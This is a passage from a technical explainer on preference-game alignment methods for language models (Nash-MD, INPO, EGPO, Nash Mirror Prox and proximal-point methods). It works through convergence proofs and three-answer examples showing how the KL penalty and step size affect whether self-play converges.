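No formula gives the best τ, and Ye and colleagues note that developers usually find it by trying several values. The results above show that setting τ at or below s/log n keeps the shortfall below s against any rival that picks from n reference samples. For a shortfall of 2 percentage points and n = 64, this gives τ = 0.0048. A much lower τ reduces the bias further but increases the effect of errors in the preference model.

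Experiments on small games show the same trade-off. *NashPG (2025)* varied the penalty strength on two simplified forms of poker with a fixed computing budget. Final exploitability was a roughly U-shaped function of penalty strength for all three algorithms tested. When the penalty was too weak, noise in the updates disrupted convergence. Too strong a penalty left the algorithm with a fixed reference far from the Nash equilibrium, but mainly slowed the two that kept updating their reference.

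The search is easier because distance from the reference changes in only one direction. Let τ₁ be smaller than τ₂, with equilibria π₁ and π₂ at divergences K₁ and K₂ from the reference. Each equilibrium scores at least one half against the other in its own penalized game:

P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − τ₁K₁ + τ₁K₂ ≥ 1/2 and P(π₂ ≻ π₁) − τ₂K₂ + τ₂K₁ ≥ 1/2.

Adding these gives (τ₂ − τ₁)(K₁ − K₂) ≥ 0, so K₁ is at least K₂, which means that lowering τ never brings the equilibrium closer to the reference.

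A developer can therefore start with a fairly strong penalty, such as τ = 0.03, and reduce it by a factor of about three at a time. At each value, annotators compare some of the trained policy's responses with the reference's, and the developer checks whether the policy wins as often as the preference model predicts. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of the human win rate is 2.5 percentage points. Once that win rate falls clearly below the prediction, the policy has moved beyond the region where the model is reliable, and the previous τ is the better choice. If the win rate still matches the prediction at the τ set by the bias limit, the developer has little reason to go lower.

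Penalty strengths from different papers need to be converted before they can be compared. Gölz and colleagues score a win as +1 and a loss as −1, which doubles every difference in payoff, so their penalty strength has to be twice as large to give the same equilibrium.

### Choosing the reference policy

A better reference reduces the bias without weakening the penalty. In the two-answer example, raising the reference's share of A from 10% to 30% raises the value of τ below which A is the more likely answer from 0.091 to 0.24. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium then gives A 76% of the time instead of 45%. Further fine-tuning the reference on good answers before the game starts can therefore have some of the effect of a smaller τ.

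If the reference is a minimax winner, the bias disappears. Every response it uses wins exactly half the time against it, so the fixed-point equation gives π_τ = π_ref for any τ. Leal's experiments confirm this on small games. With the reference fixed at a chosen equilibrium, the trained policy ended within 0.002 of it on average and had almost no exploitability. With a fixed reference that wasn't an equilibrium, exploitability was between 0.08 and 0.25. Leal measured exploitability as the sum of both players' possible gains and used a fairly strong penalty of 0.5, so these figures don't carry over directly to language models.

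Developers rarely know a minimax winner in advance, and the penalty loses its intended protection if the reference policy is far from the preference model's training data. A reasonable reference is the strongest available policy on whose responses the preference model is still accurate. If that policy came from an earlier training round, developers should have annotators compare its responses and train the preference model on those comparisons before the next round.

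## Solving by mirror descent

Mirror descent approaches the regularized equilibrium π_τ in small steps instead of solving the fixed-point equation directly. The convergence results below assume exact steps, which require the win rate of every response and a separate stored probability for each. A language model can only approximate these steps from samples.

### The multiplicative update

Without a penalty, mirror descent replaces the current policy π_t with the policy π that maximizes

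η P(π ≻ π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_t),

where η > 0 is the step size. This is the reward-training objective with P(y ≻ π_t) as the score, π_t as the reference and 1/η as the penalty strength, so the solution has the familiar form:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

Computer scientists call this rule multiplicative weights, or Hedge. The table shows one step in the three-answer game, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.75. The policy starts at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the step size is 1.

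| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Win rate against the current policy | 0.550 | 0.375 | 0.575 |
| Multiplier, exp(win rate) | 1.733 | 1.455 | 1.777 |
| New probability, after rescaling | 0.629 | 0.264 | 0.107 |

The minimax winner π⋆ of this game is uniform. KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t) is 0.2405 before the step and about 0.2438 after it, so the step moves the policy further from the equilibrium.

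### Why the policy spirals outward

Taking logarithms of the update and averaging over responses from π⋆ gives the change exactly:

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t) − η P(π⋆ ≻ π_t) + log Σ_y π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

The uniform policy wins exactly half the time against any opponent, so the middle term is always −η/2. The last term is at least η/2, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, and the average win rate of π_t against itself is one half. So the distance never falls, whatever the step size. For small η, it grows by about η²/2 times the variance of the win rates. The variance in this example is 0.00675, so the predicted rise is 0.0034, close to the actual 0.0033.

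The policy spirals because each update shifts it toward responses that beat its current mix. When it mostly gives A, it shifts toward C, then toward B, and then back toward A. To first order, the policy circles the equilibrium at a constant distance, but the second-order term pushes it outward. Near the uniform policy with η = 1, a full circuit takes about 44 steps, and each step increases the distance by about 1%. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't bring the policy any closer to the equilibrium. The usual remedy is to take a trial step before each update.

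In the COMAL paper, Liu and colleagues ran exact mirror descent on a similar game with win probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 around the cycle. The policy moved away from the equilibrium at (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Repeated rounds of DPO on fresh comparisons jumped between policies that each gave a single answer almost every time.

Mirror descent cycles only when preferences are cyclic. If one response beats all the others, π⋆ wins more than half the time against any other policy, and for small η the middle term outweighs the last one. In the two-answer game where A wins 70% of the time, each step with η = 1 multiplies A's odds by e^0.2, so A's probability rises from 10% to 99% in 34 steps.

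### Why the average converges

The same identity holds with any fixed rival π′ in place of π⋆. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound for averages of exponentials, limits the last term to η/2 + η²/8, because win rates lie between 0 and 1. Adding up T steps cancels all the divergences except the first and the last, which leaves

P(π′ ≻ π̄) − 1/2 ≤ KL(π′ ‖ π_1)/(ηT) + η/8,

where π̄ is the average of the T policies. The left side is how much π′ beats the average policy by. If it were large, π′ would have beaten the individual policies by a large margin on average, and mirror descent would have moved toward π′ in response. In the three-answer game, the rival furthest from the starting policy always gives C, at a divergence of log 10. With η = 0.04, about 11,500 steps guarantee that the average policy has exploitability of at most 0.01, although the latest policy is further from equilibrium than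 the first.

### Adding the penalty

In the penalized game, the payoff of a response also depends on how much the policy already overuses it relative to the reference. The slope of the penalized payoff at π_t is P(y ≻ π_t) − τ log[π_t(y)/π_ref(y)], up to a constant. Putting this in place of the win rate gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)), with ητ ≤ 1.

Each step shrinks the policy's log-odds toward the reference's by a fraction ητ before applying the win rates. With a uniform reference, the equilibrium of the three-answer game is uniform with or without the penalty, so the penalty changes only the path. From (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a step with η = 1 and τ = 0.1 moves the policy to (0.604, 0.272, 0.124) and reduces its distance from equilibrium from 0.2405 to 0.2002. The same step without the penalty increases the distance to 0.2438.

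The pull has to be strong enough for the step size. Linearizing the update around the uniform policy shows that each step multiplies a small distance by

√((1 − ητ)² + η²/48).

With η = 1, this factor is 1.010 without a penalty, 0.911 at τ = 0.1 and 1.0005 at τ = 0.01. So at τ = 0.01 the policy still spirals away from the equilibrium, though the penalty stops it from leaving the reference entirely. It spirals inward if η is below about 0.96. Much of the disagreement about whether mirror descent converges comes from this dependence on step size.

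### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues changed the opponent. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, uses a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ).

A geometric mixture averages log-probabilities instead of probabilities. If the policy favors A over B by 9 to 1, the reference favors B over A by 9 to 1, and ητ = 1/4, the mixture favors A by 3 to 1. Computing its probabilities requires only the current and reference models, not every past model, but sampling whole responses from the mixture is harder.

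Each step of Nash-MD does the following:

1. Form the mixture m_t.
2. Find each response's win rate against m_t.
3. Multiply m_t(y) by exp(η P(y ≻ m_t)) and rescale to get π_{t+1}(y).

Ordinary mirror descent on the penalized game also starts from m_t, as the earlier formula shows, and differs only in using win rates against the current policy π_t instead of the mixture. The difference is often small. For example, when the three-answer game starts from a reference of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with η = 1 and τ = 0.1, C's win rate on the second step is 59.1% against the current policy and 59.0% against the mixture.

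The difference changes where the algorithm stops. The regularized equilibrium is a fixed point of ordinary mirror descent at any step size, but Nash-MD with a constant step size stops at a policy that is the best reply to a mixture of itself and the reference. In the same game with η = 1.25, that policy is (54.5%, 16.0%, 29.5%), while the equilibrium is (53.8%, 18.1%, 28.1%). Nash-MD therefore reaches the equilibrium only if its step size shrinks to zero.

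### The proof for Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues prove that each step satisfies

KL(π_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The proof first bounds the distance from any policy π to the mixture:

KL(π ‖ m_t) ≤ ητ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (1 − ητ) KL(π ‖ π_t) − ητ KL(m_t ‖ π_ref).

This follows from writing out log m_t as a weighted average of two log-probabilities and bounding the rescaling constant with Jensen's inequality. The multiplicative update then gives, as in the unpenalized game,

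KL(π_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π_τ ‖ m_t) + η [1/2 − P(π_τ ≻ m_t)] + 2η².

Setting π = π_τ in the first inequality and substituting it into the second produces

KL(π_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ ‖ π_t) + η [1/2 − P_τ(π_τ ≻ m_t)] + 2η².

The two penalty terms combine with the win rate to form the penalized payoff P_τ. Since π_τ scores at least one half against every policy in the penalized game, the bracket is never positive and can be dropped. The terms combine this way only because the opponent is m_t. If the opponent were π_t, the win rate would refer to one policy and the penalty to another, and the proof would have to control the mismatch another way.

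With a constant step size, each step multiplies the error bound by 1 − ητ and adds 2η². The bound levels off where these two effects balance, at 2η/τ, which is 0.02 for τ = 0.1 and η = 0.001. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual error can be far smaller. In the example with η = 1.25, the bound is 25 but the true divergence is about 0.002.

With decreasing steps η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the floor falls as training proceeds, and the result is

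KL(π_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

The proof is by induction. If the bound holds at step t, the next error is at most

[1 − 2/(t + 2)] × 8/(τ²(t + 1)) + 8/(τ²(t + 2)²),

which is no more than 8/(τ²(t + 2)).

For an error of 0.01 at τ = 0.1, this requires about 80,000 steps. Pinsker's inequality bounds differences in probability by the square root of half the KL divergence, so an error of that size keeps every win rate within about 7 percentage points of the equilibrium's. At τ = 0.008, which Munos and colleagues used for summarization, the count is 12.5 million. Hoeffding's lemma improves the 2η² in the proof to η²/8, which divides both counts by 16, to about 5,000 and 780,000. Each step is still a full policy update, which would take many gradient steps on a language model.

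### Does ordinary mirror descent converge?

Published comparisons disagree about the convergence of mirror descent methods. Zhou and colleagues list INPO as having last-iterate convergence and online mirror descent as lacking it, although INPO's exact update is online mirror descent on the penalized game. Munos and colleagues warn that methods of this type may oscillate around the equilibrium, but they also cite a convergent multi-turn algorithm that uses the same update. Liu and colleagues list INPO and Nash-MD as converging only in the penalized game.

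The conflict is partly about which game is meant. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) notes that the last-iterate guarantee for self-play depends on KL terms in the objective and may not hold without them. The three-answer game shows that it can fail. The "No" for online mirror descent fits the textbook argument, which adds up losses over all steps and so applies only to the average iterate. That argument doesn't rule out last-iterate convergence in the penalized game.

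The second theorem in the COMAL paper settles the matter for exact updates. If

η ≤ τ/(τ² + 1/2),

ordinary mirror descent on the penalized game satisfies

KL(π_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ/2) KL(π_τ ‖ π_t).

There is no added constant, so the error shrinks to zero at a linear rate. At τ = 0.1, the largest permitted step size is 0.196. With that step size, each iteration removes about 1% of the error, so a thousandfold reduction takes about 700 iterations.

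The step size matters because the update uses win rates against the old policy, while the equilibrium condition would need them against the new one. The resulting error depends on how far the policy moved, KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t). The proof's inequality also contains this divergence with a minus sign, and when η is small relative to τ, the negative term outweighs the error. Munos and colleagues' proof instead adds a fixed 2η² at every step, even when the policy has almost stopped moving.

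*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves a sharper version, in which each step shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − ητ if ητ + η/(4τ) ≤ 1. At τ = 0.1, this condition allows a step size of up to 0.385, which achieves the thousandfold reduction in 177 steps. Both conditions are conservative for the three-answer game with a uniform reference, where small errors shrink for any η below 6.5 at this τ. All three limits on η are roughly proportional to τ when τ is small, so lowering the penalty without lowering the step size can make a convergent method cycle.

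### INPO and its assumption

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, introduced INPO to carry out the penalized update without estimating each response's win rate. The update's rescaling constant is a sum over all possible responses, but it cancels when two responses are compared. Define

h(y, y′) = log[π(y)/π(y′)] − ητ log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] − (1 − ητ) log[π_t(y)/π_t(y′)].

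The exact next policy is the one for which h(y, y′) = η [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)] for every pair. INPO samples two responses from π_t, asks which is better, and trains π to minimize

(h(y_w, y_l) − η/2)²,

where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. The target η/2 contains no win rate, yet the average loss has the right minimum. Over repeated judgments of one pair, the loss pulls h toward η [P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2]. Since h is a difference between one number for y and one for y′, it can't match a cyclic pattern pair by pair. The best least-squares fit gives each response its average margin against the sampled responses, which is its win rate against π_t minus one half. This works only if both responses come from π_t. Data from an older policy would give win rates against that policy.

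Zhang and colleagues state their results with η as the inverse of the step size. In the notation used here, their last-iterate theorem says

KL(π_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ ‖ π_t) + 8C²η²,

and the same decreasing steps as in Nash-MD give 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)). The constant C is the larger of 1 and Bτ, where B is an assumed limit on |log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]| for every policy that training can reach.

Zhou and colleagues object that the INPO paper doesn't verify this assumption and that doing so isn't straightforward. However, the assumption does hold for exact updates that start from the reference. Up to a constant, each new value of log[π_{t+1}(y)/π_ref(y)] is a weighted average of the old value and P(y ≻ π_t)/τ. The values start at zero and the win-rate terms lie between 0 and 1/τ, so the values for two responses can't differ by more than 1/τ. Both policies' probabilities sum to one, so the log-ratio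 can't be positive for every response or negative for every response. Its absolute value is therefore at most 1/τ, which gives B = 1/τ and C = 1. The objection still applies to a language model, where sampling and fitting errors can push the log-ratio beyond this limit.

The table compares the guarantees for exact updates that start from the reference policy. It uses the earlier result that KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref) is at most 1/(2τ), or 5 at τ = 0.1.

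| Result | Opponent | Step size at τ = 0.1 | Steps that guarantee an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues (Nash-MD) | mixture | decreasing | 80,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues (INPO) | current policy | decreasing | 320,000 |
| Liu and colleagues (COMAL paper) | current policy | constant, 0.196 | 630 |
| *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* | current policy | constant, 0.385 | 160 |

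The last three rows describe the same update, so their 2,000-fold range comes from the proofs and the choice of step size. The counts rise steeply as the penalty weakens. At τ = 0.008, a thousandfold reduction takes about 108,000 steps under the condition in the COMAL paper and 27,000 under the sharper condition. These counts exclude the comparisons needed to estimate an update, whose number can grow exponentially in 1/τ for INPO.

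### Conversations with several turns

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* extends mirror descent to conversations in which a person or another system replies between the model's turns. Annotators compare whole conversations because the value of a turn may depend on what follows. For instance, a clarifying question may look worse than a direct answer until the user's reply makes a much better answer possible.

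The algorithm, MTPO, needs a separate payoff for each possible turn. This payoff is the probability that the finished conversation will be preferred to the opponent's, given the conversation so far and the proposed turn, minus the expected KL penalties from that point on. The opponent's conversation starts from the original prompt, not from the current turn, so a good policy has to beat rivals that would never have reached the same point.

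Mirror descent can update each turn separately. The KL divergence between two policies' distributions over whole conversations equals the expected sum of their divergences at each turn. The paper proves that the difference between two policies' penalized payoffs is also a sum of differences at individual turns, so improving individual turns improves the whole conversation. MTPO and its variant MTPO-τ, which plays against a geometric mixture as Nash-MD does, both converge to the regularized equilibrium in the last iterate.

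Munos and colleagues point out that MTPO's guaranteed convergence rate depends on the inverse of the smallest nonzero probability under the reference policy, while the rate for their own algorithm doesn't. This is a serious weakness when an action is a whole reply, because the reference probability of a long reply can be extremely small. Treating each token as an action, which the MTPO framework allows, makes the smallest probability much larger but turns one reply into hundreds of decisions. For single replies, an algorithm can avoid this dependence even when the opponent is the current policy, since the rate in the COMAL paper depends only on η and τ.

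### A rate that adapts to the preferences

The guarantees so far are the same for a population that nearly agrees on a ranking and for one whose preferences form a strong cycle. The first case should be easier, because which responses do well depends less on the opponent. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, prove a rate that reflects this. They measure the structure of the preferences by the smallest number s for which some functions f and g satisfy

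|[P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2]/τ − f(y) − g(y′)| ≤ s for every pair of responses.

If s = 0, a response's payoff is its own score plus a term that depends only on the opponent, so the game has the same solution as penalized reward training. For larger s, the opponent's choice changes which responses have the highest payoff.

In each round, their algorithm computes the opponent's best reply to the current policy in the penalized game, then takes a mirror step against that reply. The step has a setting γ, and if γ ≤ 1/s², each round divides the KL distance from equilibrium by at least 1 + γ. With three answers, s is one third of the sum of the three margins around the loop, divided by τ. The table uses τ = 0.1 and γ = 1/s².

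| Preferences among three answers | s | Rounds for a thousandfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle in which every win is certain | 5 | 177 |
| Cycle with 75% wins | 2.5 | 47 |
| Ranking with win rates of 90%, 90% and 98.8% | 1.04 | 11 |

No preferences can have s above 1/(2τ), so the first row is the worst case. Its rate matches the sharper one for ordinary mirror descent. The gain in the last row comes entirely from knowing s, since a bound based only on the largest margin would give 168 rounds for the same ranking. Each round also takes more work because it uses win rates against both the current policy and its best reply.

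Setting γ is the main obstacle. Koriyama and Liang show that the largest sum of margins around any three responses, divided by τ, gives s to within a factor of three. A language model has too many possible responses to check every triple, and the largest sum in a sample can fall below the true maximum but never exceed it. If s is underestimated, the step is too large for the guarantee to hold. A cautious developer would therefore use s = 1/(2τ) and lose the advantage.

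If s is below 1, the algorithm can drop the term that keeps each policy near the previous one and alternate best replies. The distance from equilibrium, measured by the largest difference in the probability of any set of responses, shrinks by a factor of s² each round, with no step size to tune. Koriyama and Liang also find that most of the change happens early when s is small. The first best reply to the reference is the solution that reward training gives when each response's score is its win rate against the reference, and the second adds the main effect of the cycles. But at τ = 0.008, s < 1 requires the margins around every three responses to cancel to within 2.4 percentage points, and even the ranking in the table misses by 31 points.

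## Solving by extragradient and proximal-point methods

An extragradient method measures payoffs twice in each step. It takes an ordinary mirror-descent step to a trial policy, measures every response's win rate against that policy, then goes back to the starting point and steps again using the new win rates. The second measurement doubles the work in each step, but it stops the policy from spiraling outward and allows much larger steps when the penalty is weak.

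### The trial step

The table adds a trial step to the earlier mirror-descent example without a penalty, again with η = 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Trial policy | 0.629 | 0.264 | 0.107 |
| Win rate against the trial policy | 0.539 | 0.370 | 0.591 |
| Multiplier, exp(win rate) | 1.714 | 1.447 | 1.806 |
| New probability, after rescaling | 0.626 | 0.264 | 0.110 |

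The KL distance from the uniform equilibrium falls from 0.2405 to 0.2373, whereas the plain step raised it to 0.2438. The trial policy gives A more often and B less often than the current policy. C beats A and loses to B, so it wins more often against the trial policy, and the second step raises its probability more than the plain step did.

A short calculation shows why this damps the rotation. Let u be the trial policy and V the variance of the win rates. The change in distance from the uniform policy π⋆ is

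−η P(π⋆ ≻ u) + log Σ_y π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ u)).

The uniform policy beats u half the time, so the first term is −η/2. For small η, the second term is about η P(π_t ≻ u) + η²V/2. But u has shifted toward responses that beat π_t, so π_t beats u only about 1/2 − ηV of the time, and the two terms sum to about −η²V/2. The plain step gave +η²V/2, so to this order the trial step turns an outward drift into an inward one of the same size. In the example, the formula predicts a fall of 0.0034, and the actual fall is 0.0032.

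An extragradient step with η = 1 multiplies a small distance from the uniform policy by 0.990, while a plain mirror descent step multiplies it by 1.010. With a uniform reference and a weak penalty of τ = 0.01, the factors are 0.980 for extragradient and 1.0005 for mirror descent. At this step size, the extragradient method therefore converges, while plain mirror descent spirals outward even with the penalty.

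Galina Korpelevich introduced the extragradient method in 1976. Arkadi Nemirovski combined it with mirror descent in 2004 and called the result Mirror Prox. In 2021, Shicong Cen, Yuting Wei and Yuejie Chi proved that two versions of extragradient converge linearly in the last iterate when both players have an entropy penalty, which is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a uniform reference. A related method, optimistic multiplicative weights, reuses the previous measurement to find the trial policy, so it needs one fewer measurement per step. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that this method converges linearly in the unpenalized game, after an initial period, if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability.

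### The EGPO update

In March 2025, Zhou and colleagues adapted one of Cen, Wei and Chi's methods to preference games and called it extragradient preference optimization (EGPO). The original method updates two players, but the symmetric game needs only one policy:

u_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)),

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ u_t)).

The first line is the mirror-descent update for the penalized game. The second differs only in the opponent. For n possible responses and exact win rates, the theorem states that if

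η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1),

then from any starting policy

KL(π_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T KL(π_τ ‖ π_0).

With three answers and τ = 0.1, the largest step size permitted for EGPO is 1/7.1, or 0.141. Each step then removes 1.4% of the error, so a thousandfold reduction takes about 490 steps. The best guarantee for plain mirror descent requires 177 steps at this τ, each using one measurement instead of two. EGPO's guarantee requires fewer steps when the penalty is weak, because its step size limit barely depends on τ, while the limit for mirror descent shrinks in proportion to τ. With three answers, the crossover is at τ = 1/28, or about 0.036.

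Simulations by Zhou and colleagues fit this pattern. With exact updates and the same step size for every method, EGPO's penalized duality gap shrank at a constant rate. Plain mirror descent did about as well under stronger penalties, and EGPO's advantage was largest at τ = 0.01, the weakest penalty they tried. Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, converged at first and then leveled off at a larger gap, which is consistent with its theorem for constant step sizes.

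The dependence on n makes the theorem useless for text responses. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^940 possible replies of 200 tokens, so the permitted step size is below 10^(−940). Restricting the policy to 1,000 sensible replies still requires about 138,000 steps for a thousandfold reduction at τ = 0.1.

### Removing the number of responses

The limit on the step size is an artifact of the proof. Two months after EGPO, *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) proved a rate that doesn't depend on n. Its algorithm, Nash Mirror Prox, finds a best reply to the current policy and then a best reply to that reply, with KL penalties toward both π_ref and π_t each time. Solving these two problems exactly gives the EGPO formulas with a relabeled step size.

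In EGPO's notation, the new theorem allows η = 2/(1 + 2τ) whenever τ is at most 1/2. At τ = 0.1 this is 1.67, about twelve times the EGPO limit for three answers. Starting from the reference policy, the result after K steps is

KL(π_τ ‖ π_K) ≤ (1 + 2τ)^(−K)/(2τ).

The reason n drops out can be seen from a single inequality. Comparing the two steps with the equilibrium condition gives

KL(π_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ ‖ π_t) + E − (1 − ητ) KL(u_t ‖ π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ u_t).

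The error E arises because the second step uses win rates against u_t, while the first used win rates against π_t. Preference probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so E is at most η/2 times the product of two distances, from π_t to u_t and from u_t to π_{t+1}. Each distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all responses. Pinsker's inequality then gives

E ≤ η √(KL(u_t ‖ π_t) × KL(π_{t+1} ‖ u_t)).

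The two negative terms cancel this whenever η²/4 ≤ 1 − ητ. This condition holds for the step size above and does not depend on the number of responses.

Plain mirror descent has a similar error term, but it is the product of the distance moved in the step and the distance left to the equilibrium. The only term that offsets the second factor has weight ητ, so the step size has to shrink with τ. In the extragradient method, both factors are distances moved within the step, and each is offset by a negative term whose weight does not shrink with τ.

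The table gives the number of steps that guarantee a thousandfold reduction in the KL bound.

| Guarantee | Measurements per step | 3 answers, τ = 0.1 | 1,000 answers, τ = 0.1 | 3 answers, τ = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (mirror descent) | 1 | 177 | 177 | 27,000 |
| Zhou and colleagues (EGPO) | 2 | 487 | 138,000 | 6,050 |
| Tiapkin and colleagues (Nash Mirror Prox) | 2 | 38 | 38 | 436 |

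The last two rows describe the same exact update. Tiapkin and colleagues know of no lower bound for this problem, so a faster method may exist.

The logarithms of all the probabilities also converge uniformly. This is stronger than convergence in KL divergence, which gives little weight to rare responses. If a response has an equilibrium probability of one in a million and π_K makes it a hundred times rarer, the error adds only about 0.000005 to KL(π_τ ‖ π_K). At τ = 0.1, the uniform result guarantees that after 85 steps the odds between any two responses, however rare, are within about 10% of their equilibrium value.

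Tiapkin and colleagues state their rate in "preference queries", but each query in the exact algorithm must return the win rate of every response, which is impossible for a language model.

### Noisy win rates

With sampled comparisons, the win rates contain errors. The EGPO theorem covers errors that average to zero, are independent across responses and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². The contraction rate stays the same, and the bound on the expected KL divergence gains a constant:

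4σ² log(3n)/τ.

For three answers and τ = 0.1, this floor is 88σ². An average of m comparisons has a variance of at most 1/(4m), so a floor of 0.01 requires about 2,200 comparisons per answer for each measurement. The corresponding guarantee for exploitability in the penalized game is much weaker, so a floor of 0.01 there requires about 229,000 comparisons per answer.

The actual noise is probably far less harmful than the KL bound suggests. The bound's floor doesn't depend on η, even though smaller steps average the errors over more measurements. A linear approximation near the uniform equilibrium gives a floor of about 0.23σ² at the largest step size the theorem permits, and the estimated floor is roughly proportional to η. By this estimate, six comparisons per answer would be enough to reach 0.01.

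A second kind of error comes from solving each step approximately, which is unavoidable with a neural network. In the first version of their paper, Tiapkin and colleagues show that if the error in the logarithm of every probability is at most e in every step, the final shortfall in the penalized game is at most 4√e/τ. At τ = 0.1, this guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.01 only if e is about 6 × 10^(−8) or smaller. Their bound on the number of samples per gradient estimate grows as 1/e², and at that e this factor alone exceeds 10^14.

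### The proximal-point view

A proximal-point method makes the trial policy u_t equal to the final policy π_{t+1}, so the error E in the proof is zero and the step can be arbitrarily large. Bernard Martinet proposed this kind of method in 1970, and Mirror Prox began as an approximation to it.

In preference games, each proximal-point step solves a complete game with an added penalty for leaving the last solution. The first player's payoff is

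P_τ(π ≻ π′) − ρ KL(π ‖ π_t) + ρ KL(π′ ‖ π_t),

where ρ is the strength of the added penalty. The next policy π_{t+1} is the equilibrium of this game. The two penalties combine into one of strength λ = τ + ρ toward a geometric mixture of the reference and the last solution:

r_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(τ/λ) π_t(y)^(ρ/λ).

The inner game is therefore an ordinary penalized preference game with a stronger penalty and a different reference. Its equilibrium differs from π_τ unless π_t already equals π_τ, but each exact solution multiplies the bound on KL(π_τ ‖ π_t) by ρ/(τ + ρ).

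A larger ρ makes the inner game easier to solve but requires more outer steps. At τ = 0.1, setting ρ = 0.1 halves the error at each outer step, so ten steps reduce it about a thousandfold, but the inner game has a penalty of 0.2. With ρ = 0.9, the inner game has a penalty of 1, but the same reduction takes 66 outer steps.

With a stronger inner penalty, even very simple solvers work. For example, alternating best replies converge for any inner penalty above 1/2, because this keeps the measure s from Koriyama and Liang below 1. At τ = 0.008, choosing ρ = 0.992 would make each best reply in the inner game at least halve the error, and the outer loop would then need about 860 steps.

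The extragradient method computes only two best replies. The first is an estimate of the solution, and the second corrects it. Computing more replies would bring the result closer to a true proximal-point step.

The 2026 revision of the paper by Tiapkin and colleagues, retitled *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analyzes an outer loop whose inner solutions are only approximate. At an exact inner solution, every response has the same payoff once the penalties for overuse are included. Let ε bound the square of half the largest difference between these adjusted payoffs, averaged over prompts. Then after t outer steps

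KL(π_τ ‖ π_t) ≤ (1 + τ/(2ρ))^(−t) KL(π_τ ‖ π_0) + 2ε/τ².

For a floor of 0.01, the adjusted payoffs may differ by up to 0.014 at τ = 0.1, but by only 0.001 at τ = 0.008. This limit applies to every response, including those the policy almost never gives, so a low average error is not enough.

### When plain self-play is stable

The revision solves the inner game by self-play with gradient steps. Each iteration holds the current policy π_t fixed as the opponent and takes one gradient step of size γ in the parameters θ on the payoff P(π_θ ≻ π_t) − λ KL(π_θ ‖ r), where r is the inner game's reference policy. The updated policy then becomes the new opponent.

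This differs from ordinary optimization because each update changes the payoffs. A step that improves the policy against its old opponent may leave it more exploitable, as happened when plain mirror descent spiraled outward. The theorem uses three constants to limit the effect:

- G limits how much the policy can change when the parameters change. A parameter change of length d changes the probabilities by at most Gd in total.
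- L limits how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move.
- m ensures that the gradient isn't small when the policy is far from equilibrium. The gradient's squared length is at least 2m times the exploitability in the penalized game.

The stability condition is

λm ≥ G².

If this condition holds and γ ≤ 1/(2L), each step with an exact gradient multiplies the penalized exploitability by at most 1 − γm/2, so the last iterate converges linearly.

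The condition compares the gain from a step with the harm from changing the opponent. The gain grows with m, and a larger G makes the opponent change more when the parameters move. A stronger penalty λ reduces the harm by keeping the best reply close to the current policy, so a small change in the opponent has less effect on exploitability.

When a tabular policy is written in the usual softmax form, each response's probability is proportional to exp(θ_y), and the gradient for θ_y is proportional to the probability of y, so a policy that has almost dropped a good response recovers it very slowly. Tiapkin and colleagues add a correction after each step that raises the probability of any response that falls below a set fraction of its probability under a fixed baseline policy. The added probability is taken from the response whose probability is highest relative to that baseline. They prove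 that the correction never increases the penalized exploitability if the fraction is small enough.

Even with the correction, their constants require a large λ. For n responses and a uniform reference, λ must be at least n(n + 1), which is 12 for three responses and about a million for 1,000. A penalty of 12 is strong enough to keep the odds between any two responses in the inner game's equilibrium within 9% of their odds under the inner reference.

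The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Near the uniform equilibrium of the three-answer game, self-play with exact gradients and a uniform reference converges for any positive penalty if the steps are small enough. The condition requires large penalties because its proof has to cover every preference pattern and starting point.

### Noise and growing batches

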